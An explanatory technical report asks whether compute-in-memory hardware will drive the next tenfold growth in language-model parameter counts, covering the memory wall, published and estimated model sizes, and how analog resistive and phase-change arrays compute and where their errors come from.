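# Compute-in-memory hardware and the next tenfold increase in AI model size

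## Why memory limits large models

Compute-in-memory (CIM) is computer hardware in which the memory array itself does multiplication and addition on the values it stores. An ordinary computer keeps memory and processor apart, so every number has to move from memory to the processor before the processor can use it. This works well enough for most programs but poorly for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models use an enormous quantity of stored numbers and do very little arithmetic on each one.

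### Parameters, training and inference

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its parameters are the learned numbers in those calculations. Most are weights, multipliers that determine how strongly one value in the network affects another. Engineers often call any parameter stored in hardware a weight. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through dozens of layers, each with its own tables of weights.

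Nearly all the work in a layer is matrix-vector multiplication. For example, if a weight matrix has 2 and 1 in its first row and 0 and 3 in its second, and the input vector is 4 and 5, the first output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. Each of the four weights is used in one multiplication. Real matrices are larger but work the same way. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 59 million weights each, and every weight takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per token.

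Training finds good values for a model's parameters. The network makes predictions on example data, and backpropagation calculates a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters a little. For the largest models, this cycle runs for months on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026). Inference is the use of the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. It begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase that follows, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

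A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a layer holds many sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model stores far more parameters (its total parameters) than it uses to process any one token (its active parameters). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion total parameters and 12.9 billion active ones. The experts that one token skips must stay in memory because the router may pick them for the next token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) points out that this design helps training but hurts inference, because a model can grow a great deal for a modest increase in training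 cost, but serving the larger model takes more memory.

### The memory wall

AI processors keep most of their weights in DRAM, the standard main-memory chip. Data-centre operators favour an expensive variety called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which stacks of DRAM dies sit right beside the processor. Fetching a number from either kind of memory takes far more energy than using it. According to Lemieux and Overton, multiplying two 16-bit numbers on a 7-nanometre chip takes 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading 64 bits from HBM2, a 2016 version of HBM, takes 350. That read delivers four 16-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes about 88 picojoules, some 400 times the energy needed to multiply by it. For ordinary DDR memory, the ratio is about 1,500.

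The ratio depends on which memory and arithmetic are compared. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (Khan, de Lima and colleagues, 2023) puts it at only 10 to 100. Newer memory also uses less energy per bit. *RPU* (2026), which proposes an inference chip, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, while Lemieux and Overton give about 5.5 for HBM2. At the HBM3E rate, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 55 picojoules and fetching a 4-bit weight takes 14.

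For ordinary DRAM, though, the energy gap between memory reads and arithmetic seems to have widened. An older table for 45-nanometre chips, which Emer and Sze use in their MIT course (*Advanced Technologies*, 2026), lists 640 picojoules for a 32-bit DRAM read and 3.7 for a 32-bit multiplication. The 7-nanometre figures work out at 650 and 1.3, so the energy for a multiplication fell by nearly two-thirds while the energy for a DRAM read did not fall.

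Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured the power used by the memory in three Nvidia H200 GPUs under a test program designed to draw a lot of power. The memory drew up to 248 watts per GPU, about 35% of each GPU's 700-watt budget. Ordinary workloads may well draw less.

The gap between arithmetic and memory has widened in speed as well as energy, and "memory wall" refers to both. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that, over twenty years, every two years brought a threefold increase in the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware but only a 1.6-fold increase in DRAM bandwidth (the rate at which DRAM delivers data). Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew roughly 59,000-fold and bandwidth roughly 110-fold.

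Processors also have faster memory, called SRAM, on the same chip as the logic. A 64-bit read from a small block of SRAM uses 7.5 picojoules in Lemieux and Overton's table, nearly fifty times less than a read from HBM2. But SRAM takes up more space, because a cell usually needs six transistors for each bit, while a DRAM cell needs one. Cerebras and Groq built large processors that relied on SRAM alone, but language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and, as Ma and Patterson recount, both companies had to add external DRAM.

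### Operations per byte

The memory wall matters most during decode, when the model generates its output one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory, use it once, and then read the whole set again for the next token. The time per token is therefore at least the number of bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, applies this rule to Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on eight of Google's TPU v5e processors. With one conversation in progress, the minimum is about 5 milliseconds per token, and faster arithmetic would not lower it.

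Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs per byte moved to or from memory. In a matrix-vector multiplication, each weight accounts for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a two-byte weight gives an intensity of 1. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research institute, calculates that Nvidia's B200 GPU needs about 280 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. At an intensity of 1, a single conversation uses less than 1% of what the chip can compute. Engineers call such a task memory-bound.

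The standard remedy is to process many requests together in a batch, so that they share each reading of the weights. Suppose a layer has D × F weights of two bytes each and the batch contains B tokens. The processor performs 2 × B × D × F operations and, when B is much smaller than D and F, reads about 2 × D × F bytes, so the intensity is about B operations per byte. A TPU v5e performs 197 trillion operations per second and reads 820 billion bytes per second, a ratio of 240, so it needs a batch of about 240 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. Storing each weight in one byte, with the arithmetic still at 16 bits, halves that to 120. Training and prefill reach these batch sizes easily because they process hundreds or thousands of tokens with the same weights at once.

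Batching also divides the energy used to read the weights among requests. A dense model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each has 500 gigabytes of weights, and reading them all once at 3.44 picojoules per bit takes about 14 joules. A request processed alone uses that much for every token, but in a batch of 100 each request's share is 0.14 joules per token.

Batches that large are hard to assemble without making users wait, and mixture-of-experts models need even larger ones because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, a batch of 240 tokens gives each expert an average of 7.5. Raising that average to 240 would take a batch of 7,680.

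The other obstacle is the KV cache, the stored intermediate results of a conversation (its "keys" and "values"), which a language model rereads for every new token. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation at each step, but it grows with every token. Each conversation added to a batch also brings its own cache to read, so the intensity of this part of the work stays near 1 at any batch size. For Llama 2 13B, a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache, so four such conversations take more memory than the model's 26 gigabytes of weights. How To Scale Your Model calculates that going from 1 such conversation to 240 would raise the eight processors' total output from about 200 tokens per second to only 960. The 240 conversations would not fit anyway, because they need about 1,600 gibibytes of memory and the processors have 128.

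The size of the cache depends on the model's design. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, can need 3 terabytes of cache, three times the size of its weights, at a batch of 512 and a context of 2,048 tokens (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Transformer Acceleration Through Processing-in-Memory Architectures*). Later designs, including Llama 3 70B, let several parts of the attention mechanism (which relates each token to earlier ones) share the same keys and values, which shrinks the cache. Patel and Singh calculate that a single conversation of 128,000 tokens with Llama 3 70B would still take up 43 gigabytes of cache beside 140 gigabytes of weights. Unlike the weights, the cache changes with every token, which matters for hardware built around fixed weights.

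### Bytes per parameter

Memory also has to hold the whole model, so the capacity needed depends on the number of total parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters needs 5 terabytes for its weights. Real 4-bit formats take slightly more. Nvidia's NVFP4, for example, attaches an 8-bit scale factor to every 16 weights, which brings the total to about 5.6 terabytes. The KV caches need additional memory.

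Training needs far more memory, usually estimated at 16 bytes per parameter. This estimate comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory. It assumes mixed-precision training, in which most arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running statistics for every parameter.

| What memory must hold | Bytes per parameter | For 10 trillion parameters |
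|---|---|---|
| **Serving:** 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 5 TB |
| **Training:** 16-bit weights | 2 | 20 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 20 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 40 TB |
| Adam's two statistics, 32 bits each | 8 | 80 TB |
| **Training, total** | **16** | **160 TB** |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) describes the master copy as necessary for stable training at mixed precision. The total depends on the accounting convention. The textbook chapter estimates that a 13-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes for parameters and optimiser, or about 11 bytes per parameter. It also adds around 2.5 terabytes for activations, the intermediate values that backpropagation needs later, which the 16-byte figure leaves out. So 160 terabytes is a reasonable round number for the model's own state, but too low for a whole training run.

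No single processor comes close to either total. The largest HBM4 stack in Ma and Patterson's comparison holds 64 gibibytes. A processor with eight of those stacks would have about half a terabyte, so the hypothetical model would need at least ten such processors to serve and nearly 300 to train. DRAM density is also growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson note that die capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling the 8-gigabit die of 2014 will take more than ten.

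Memory capacity limits training more than bandwidth does, because training reuses each weight across many tokens. Both limit decoding. A technology that avoids moving weights does not necessarily provide room to store more of them.

### The question and three answers

Engineers have three broad ways to bring arithmetic closer to memory. In compute-in-memory, the storage cells and the circuits at the edge of their array do the multiplying and adding, so the weights can stay in place. Processing in DRAM (PIM) puts small digital processors on the DRAM chip, next to the memory banks. Near-memory computing places a processor very close to the memory, for example directly beneath it, but keeps the two separate.

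The literature uses these names loosely. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory (PIM) from near-memory designs by whether the processor and memory share a die. Khan and colleagues class DRAM chips with added processors as near-memory, while Yang and colleagues use "processing-in-memory" for arrays of resistive cells that do the arithmetic themselves, which are called compute-in-memory in this report.

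*Compute-In-Memory Technologies for Deep Learning Acceleration* (Meng and Lu, 2024) reviewed a decade of chips and concluded that the main advantage of compute-in-memory comes from eliminating DRAM reads for weights while the model runs. A chip can do that only if its arrays hold all the weights at once. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 5 terabytes of memory that can also compute.

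There are three possible answers to whether compute-in-memory will drive the next tenfold increase in the number of parameters in trained models. The first is that it will, because once weights no longer move between memory and processor, the energy and time spent reading them stop limiting model size. The second is that conventional memory, pooled across many tightly linked processors, will hold such models first. The third is that memory is secondary, and developers choose a model's size based on what training and serving cost and how much data they have.

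## How large models are now, and what a tenfold increase would mean

The companies behind most leading models keep the parameter counts secret. The largest model in general use with a published count is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Some closed models may be larger, and at least two research teams have trained much larger models as demonstrations.

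### Published sizes

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably had ten times as many as GPT-3, though OpenAI has never published the figure. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses 1.8 trillion, and *Model sizes are exploding* (Lynley, 2026) gives roughly 1.7 trillion.

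Erdil calculated that if that pace had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. They shrank instead, partly because demand for AI products had made cheaper models more attractive. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

Models have since grown again. Open-weight models provide the best record of this growth, because anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters.

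| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | 2018 | 117 million | Developer |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | Developer |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | Outside estimate |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Developer |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Press and researchers |
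| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Developer |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Developer, through the press |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | Second-hand summary |

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A year later, the largest Chinese models before the release of Kimi K3 were DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, both with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. The Chinese developer MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). The figure for Mistral Large 4 is the least certain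 of the recent ones because it comes from SnipVote's *Mistral's new 1T model aims to leapfrog closed and open rivals* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries of a news article.

Moonshot's launch announcement for Kimi K3, Kimi (2026), gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters and says that the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, but it leaves out the number of active parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated 50 billion. The abstract of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), later gave 104 billion. The outside estimate was about half the reported figure, even though the total and the number of experts were public.

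Total and active parameters have grown at very different rates. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer per token, because GPT-3 is dense and uses all its parameters for every token. Memory has to hold all of a model's parameters, so a "tenfold increase" here means a tenfold increase in total parameters.

By that measure, recent growth has been uneven. Kimi K3 is 2.8 times the size of Kimi K2, released a year earlier, but only about 1.6 times the estimated size of GPT-4, released more than three years before K3.

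### Estimating closed models from speed and price

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their current models. Outsiders usually estimate them from the models' speed and price. Because reading the active weights limits decoding speed, a provider that sells fast, cheap output is probably running a fairly small model.

For example, Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled the cost of running scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on Nvidia H200 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. A copy about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price, which gave him an estimate of 200 billion parameters.

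He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It depends on the company's profit margin, hardware and batch size, none of which outsiders know. It also assumes that GPT-4o has the same proportion of active parameters as GPT-4. That assumption is riskier now that the proportion varies so much between models. Mixtral 8×7B uses 28% of its parameters for each token, while Kimi K3 uses less than 4%.

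Epoch AI, the research group that published Erdil's article, keeps a database of models and grades its estimates by confidence. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that there should be a 90% chance that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Two speculative estimates therefore cannot establish that one model is ten times the size of another.

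### Estimating closed models from what they know

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead tried to estimate a model's size by measuring how many obscure facts it can recall. A model has to store such facts, like the year a minor university opened, in its parameters because it cannot work them out as it would the answer to a sum. Earlier experiments suggest that a parameter holds about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

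Li assembled 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 came from the public database Wikidata, 345 were about computer-science researchers, and the remaining 97 were mostly easier questions added by hand. He sorted them into seven tiers of 200 by testing six models of increasing size. A question went into the third tier, for instance, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Portugal. The fourth includes one about when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and the fifth includes one that requires Martina Zitterbart's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author.

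In the first version of the study, a correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct answer about a researcher 0.5, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model's score was the average over the seven tiers. Li ran the test on 89 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.917 (a perfect fit would be 1). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li gave it the same questions and solved the equation for N. This produced 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6.

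Because the equation uses a logarithm, small differences in score become large differences in estimated size. A model with a trillion parameters should score about 0.57. A score of about 0.72, only 0.15 points higher, gives an estimate of 9.7 trillion, almost ten times as large.

### The reanalysis

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two flaws that together inflated the largest estimates.

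One was that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper allowed scores below zero. This mostly helped small models, which often answer hard questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. Removing the floor lowered the scores of models under a billion parameters from around 0.05 to around −0.39, but lowered those of models above 500 billion parameters only from 0.57 to 0.51.

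The floor therefore made small and large models look more alike than they were, which flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, the same gain in score implies a larger gain in size. An extra 0.1 points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it. The difference matters most for closed models that score higher than any model used to fit the line.

The other flaw was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder tiers. Of the 345 questions about researchers, 86 used a name that at least two well-cited researchers share. One Wikidata question asked which country Cape Simpson is in. The only accepted answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson, so a model that answered "the United States" lost a point for a defensible answer.

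After removing the floor and the flagged questions, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. The fit loosened, to an R² of 0.815. They asked readers not to rely on the 1.5 trillion figure either, since their point was that modest changes in method could change the estimate several-fold.

Li has since revised the study and thanked them for the corrections. The new version drops 89 faulty questions, uses 93 open models, and gives wrong answers 0 points instead of −1, so the floor no longer matters. It now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters.

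| Version | Wrong answers | Questions used | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1, with a floor of 0 per tier | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion | about 3 to 29 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1, no floor | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion | about 0.3 to 9 trillion |
| Li, revised | 0 | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The revised version is an improvement but still has problems. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3, but some were far worse. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, for example, was estimated at 490 billion. The calibration set includes only two sizes of a trillion parameters or more, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so every estimate above 1.6 trillion extends the line beyond the data. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be a good test, since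 both are larger than any model Li used to fit the line.

Refusals also distort the results. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 has 236 billion. He attributes the drop to the later models declining to answer more often, which is scored the same as not knowing, and he treats estimates for such models as lower bounds. He also discloses that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his direction. That is no reason to dismiss the paper, but closer checking would have caught errors like the mismatch between the first paper and its code.

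The broader findings are more reliable than the individual estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that recall of obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and that total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do. The method could therefore complement estimates from speed and price, which depend heavily on active parameters. But it cannot yet establish whether GPT-5.5 is smaller than Kimi K3 or several times larger.

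### What developers have said about larger models

Elon Musk has been unusually open about the sizes of the models at his company xAI. In November 2025 he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and come out in 2026. He later said that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre, the largest with 10 trillion parameters, according to a Russian-language news report on vc.ru, *Илон Маск заявил, что xAI обучает модель на 10 трлн параметров*.

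A run in progress is weaker evidence than a finished model, because developers can stop a run or withhold the result. xAI's Grok V9-Medium, which did finish training in June 2026, has 1.5 trillion parameters. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) describes it as about three times the size of the model xAI was then offering to users.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is also rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters. According to vc.ru, the rumour came from developers who had read leaked drafts from Anthropic's website. Anthropic confirmed that it was working on its largest model yet but did not give a parameter count. The rumour may be right, but an unconfirmed figure is a poor basis for measuring growth.

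### Record-size demonstrations

Researchers passed 10 trillion parameters years ago, in experiments that tested training methods. In 2021 a team at Alibaba trained M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 GPUs in ten days. To reduce the computing resources needed, they started with a much smaller model in which all the layers shared one set of parameters. Later in the run they gave each layer its own copy and let the copies diverge, so the model had 10 trillion separate parameters for only part of its training.

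In 2022, Chinese researchers described BaGuaLu, a system that trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters on a new Sunway supercomputer, at more than a billion billion operations per second. They also reported that it could train a model with 174 trillion parameters. People tend to repeat this larger number, but it describes what the machine could hold and process, and does not mean that anyone trained a model of that size until it was useful.

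Neither project led to a widely used model, but they show that fitting an enormous number of parameters into a training system is a different problem from training them well. Although Kimi K2 has a tenth as many parameters as M6-10T, Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, and people use it.

### Choosing a baseline

The size reached by a tenfold increase depends on which of these models one starts from. The table below gives three possibilities, with the memory needed for the weights at 4 bits each and for training at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

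| Starting point | Ten times larger | 4-bit weights | Training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 28 trillion | 14 TB | about 450 TB |
| M6-10T, or the run Musk announced, 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 50 TB | 1,600 TB |
| BaGuaLu's claimed capability, 174 trillion | 1,740 trillion | 870 TB | about 28,000 TB |

The highest target, 1.74 quadrillion parameters, is ten times 174 trillion, a size no useful model has reached. The middle target has a more realistic starting point, since xAI or Anthropic may already have a working model with around 10 trillion parameters. But if the starting size comes from a rumour or an unfinished training run, nobody can tell when the tenfold increase has happened.

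The rest of this report therefore uses Kimi K3 as the baseline. The target is a model that has been trained, is in use, and has at least 28 trillion total parameters. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's size, and anyone can check it against the released weights.

This is the easiest of the three targets, and it may be easier than it looks. If a closed model already has 10 trillion parameters, its developer needs to grow it only 2.8 times to reach 28 trillion, about the same increase as Moonshot made between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. A smaller remaining increase leaves less time for compute-in-memory to mature before a developer reaches the target, which favours the memory that data centres already use.

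## How compute-in-memory works

Compute-in-memory arrays would have to hold all 14 terabytes of the 28-trillion-parameter target model's weights to avoid fetching them. Designs differ greatly in capacity. Arrays of non-volatile cells, which keep their contents without power, and DRAM chips with built-in arithmetic can store a model for as long as people use it. SRAM arrays compute quickly and accurately, but they are too bulky to hold a large model, so they have to copy in its weights a piece at a time.

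All of these designs carry out matrix-vector multiplication. Most research papers measure a single macro, meaning one memory array with the circuits that let it compute. A full chip contains many macros, plus digital circuits for the network's other operations.

### Multiplying with resistors

Digital computers represent numbers with binary digits, while analog computers use the size of a physical quantity such as a voltage or current, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026). In an analog array of non-volatile cells, each weight is a cell's conductance, G, or how easily current flows through it, and each input is a voltage, V. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is I = G × V, so the cell multiplies its weight by the input when current passes through it.

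Addition needs no extra circuitry either. When two cells feed the same wire, their currents add. *Compute In Memory*, a set of MIT slides by Sze and Emer, gives the total current as I = V₁ × G₁ + V₂ × G₂.

The matrix from the earlier example has 2 and 1 in its first row and 0 and 3 in its second, and the input vector is 4 and 5. If one unit of weight is 10 microsiemens (µS) of conductance and one unit of input is 0.05 volts, the inputs become 0.2 and 0.25 volts on two horizontal wires. Each vertical wire collects the current for one output, so the first row of the matrix is laid out along the first vertical wire.

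| | First output wire | Second output wire |
|---|---|---|
| Input 4 (0.2 V) | 20 µS passes 4 µA | 0 µS passes 0 µA |
| Input 5 (0.25 V) | 10 µS passes 2.5 µA | 30 µS passes 7.5 µA |
| Total current | 6.5 µA | 7.5 µA |
| Result, at 0.5 µA per unit | 13 | 15 |

All four multiplications and both additions happen at once. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in one step. The weights stay in their cells, so engineers call such hardware weight-stationary.

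Several kinds of cell can hold an adjustable conductance. Resistive memory (RRAM) has a thin layer of metal oxide between two electrodes, and a strong electric field creates a conducting filament through the oxide. Phase-change memory (PCM) contains a material that conducts well when it is crystalline and poorly when its atoms are disordered. A flash cell is a transistor whose trapped charge controls how much current it passes. All three can hold conductances between fully on and fully off, so one cell can represent several bits.

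Conductance cannot be negative, but about half of a network's weights usually are, so chips commonly represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. A weight of −3 in the example would be 0 µS in the positive cell and 30 µS in the negative one. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes NeuRRAM, a chip with 3 million RRAM cells that uses this method. NeuRRAM drives the two cells of a pair with opposite voltages, so the subtraction takes place on the wire. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES chip, which uses four PCM cells for each weight, two for each sign.

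### Getting numbers in and out

The rest of the chip is digital, so the array needs converters at both ends. At the input, a circuit could turn each number into a different voltage, as in the example. But real cells do not follow Ohm's law exactly. In *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017), an experiment with a million PCM cells, the current was not quite proportional to the voltage, so the researchers had to use a modified "pseudo" Ohm's law.

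Many chips avoid the problem by keeping the voltage fixed and varying the time. HERMES makes the pulse longer for a larger input, so an input of 5 delivers five times as much charge as an input of 1. NeuRRAM sends the bits of an input separately and collects charge more often for the higher bits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the chip collects charge once for the lowest bit and four times for the highest, five times in all.

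On the output side, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the total current or charge into a number. Each HERMES core has 256 ADCs, one for every row of its array. The current drives an oscillator, which runs faster when the current is larger, and the ADC outputs a 12-bit count of the oscillator's cycles. NeuRRAM's ADCs use a binary search. They compare the stored charge with a fixed threshold, add or subtract some charge, and compare again, halving the amount they add or subtract each time. Each comparison yields one bit of the output.

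These converters take up much of the space and energy that the array saves. *WWW* (2023), a study of when compute-in-memory is beneficial, describes them as the main bottleneck of analog macros in area, delay and energy. Designers often share one converter among several columns, which then have to be read one at a time. If every row conducts at once, the circuits at the edge of the array need big transistors to handle the total current, so many chips switch on only a fraction of the rows at a time and add up the partial results, which causes further delay.

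Wan and colleagues found a way to use all the rows together by leaving the output wire disconnected from any current source and letting it settle to a voltage, which is the average of the input voltages weighted by the conductances. In the worked example, the first wire settles at 6.5 µA ÷ 30 µS, or about 0.217 volts. The total conductance on each wire is known in advance, so the chip can multiply by 30 µS afterwards to recover the 6.5 µA.

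### Sources of error in analog arrays

A digital multiplication gives the same answer every time, but an analog one depends on the physical state of the cells and wires. Le Gallo and colleagues measured how much this matters on all 64 cores of a HERMES chip. They wrote a random weight matrix W to each core, sent it 2,048 random input vectors, and compared the outputs with exact calculations. From the outputs they could also work out which weights, Ŵ, the core had really stored. This let them split the error into two parts:

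measured output − Wx = (Ŵx − Wx) + (measured output − Ŵx)

The first bracket is the error from storing the wrong weights. The second is the error from all other sources, including uneven converters, noise during reading, leakage and voltage lost along the wires.

Inaccurate weights accounted for most of the error when each weight used a single cell. Setting a conductance precisely is difficult because the same pulse affects different cells differently. HERMES therefore writes by trial and error. It resets the cells, sends a pulse, reads the conductance, and adjusts the next pulse based on the error. It stops within 5 units of the target on the converter's scale, or after 30 attempts. The largest weight on one cell is 80 units, so the chip can accept a weight that is off by about 6% of the maximum. Spreading large weights over two cells doubles the maximum to 160 units and halves the error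 relative to it.

Even so, the core performed about as well as a digital core with 3-bit weights when it used one cell per weight. When it used two, its performance was between that of digital cores with 3-bit and 4-bit weights. That precision is close to the 4 bits developers now use to serve many large models, but it leaves no margin.

Conductance also changes after writing. In PCM it falls according to

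G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

where t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν is the drift exponent. Suppose that ν is 0.05. When the elapsed time reaches a thousand times t₀, the cell has 71% of its original conductance. The chip can correct for this by scaling up all of a core's outputs, and *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* describes a way to find the right factor by periodically reading the combined conductance of a sample of cells. But ν varies from cell to cell. A cell with an exponent of 0.06 would be down to 66%, and after a correction meant for 71% it would still be about 7% too low. Le Gallo and colleagues saw errors of this kind grow over time despite the correction.

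Drift and read noise are still active research problems. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) presents a new PCM cell that suppresses both and needs less current to write. RRAM drifts less than PCM, according to Khan and colleagues, but varies more from cell to cell.

Voltage drop along the wires is harder to correct with a single factor. Metal wires have some resistance, so a cell at the far end of one receives slightly less than the intended voltage. If 256 cells each draw 1 µA through a shared stretch of wire with a resistance of 20 ohms, the voltage drops by about 5 millivolts, or 2.6% of a 0.2-volt input. The loss depends on how much current the other cells draw, so it changes with every input. It also grows with the size of the array, which is one reason designers build many small arrays instead of one huge one.

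Finally, the ADC rounds its output. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can need 24 bits, far more than a practical converter provides. Sze and Emer describe one remedy, a design called RAELLA that makes the sums smaller by storing only each weight's difference from a common centre. For the weights 15, 10 and 14 and the inputs 4, 2 and 1, the full sum is 94. With a centre of 13, the array stores 2, −3 and 1 and produces a sum of only 3. A digital circuit adds the inputs to get 7, multiplies by 13 to get 91, and adds the 3. Combined with further slicing of weights and inputs, this reduces the range the converter has to cover by a factor of 1,024, or ten bits.

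Neural networks tolerate some of these errors, particularly if developers train them with artificial noise. After such training, an image classifier with 1.9 million weights scored 92.81% on HERMES and 93.67% in software. In simulations, most of the drop in accuracy came from wrong weights, and 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points came from rounding.

Language models may tolerate less noise than some other neural networks. *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (Yoshioka, Ando and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which researchers added noise to two image classifiers. A convolutional network, the older type, kept almost the same accuracy whether the typical error was 3% or 18% of the correct result. A vision transformer became much less accurate with only slightly more noise. Large language models are also transformers, so good results with small convolutional networks are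 weak evidence that analog arrays can run language models well.

### Adding charge instead of current

Analog computation is more accurate with SRAM. An SRAM cell stores a single bit as a 0 or 1, so it has no conductance that must be set or that can drift. Charge-based designs give each cell a small capacitor and use the capacitors to do the addition.

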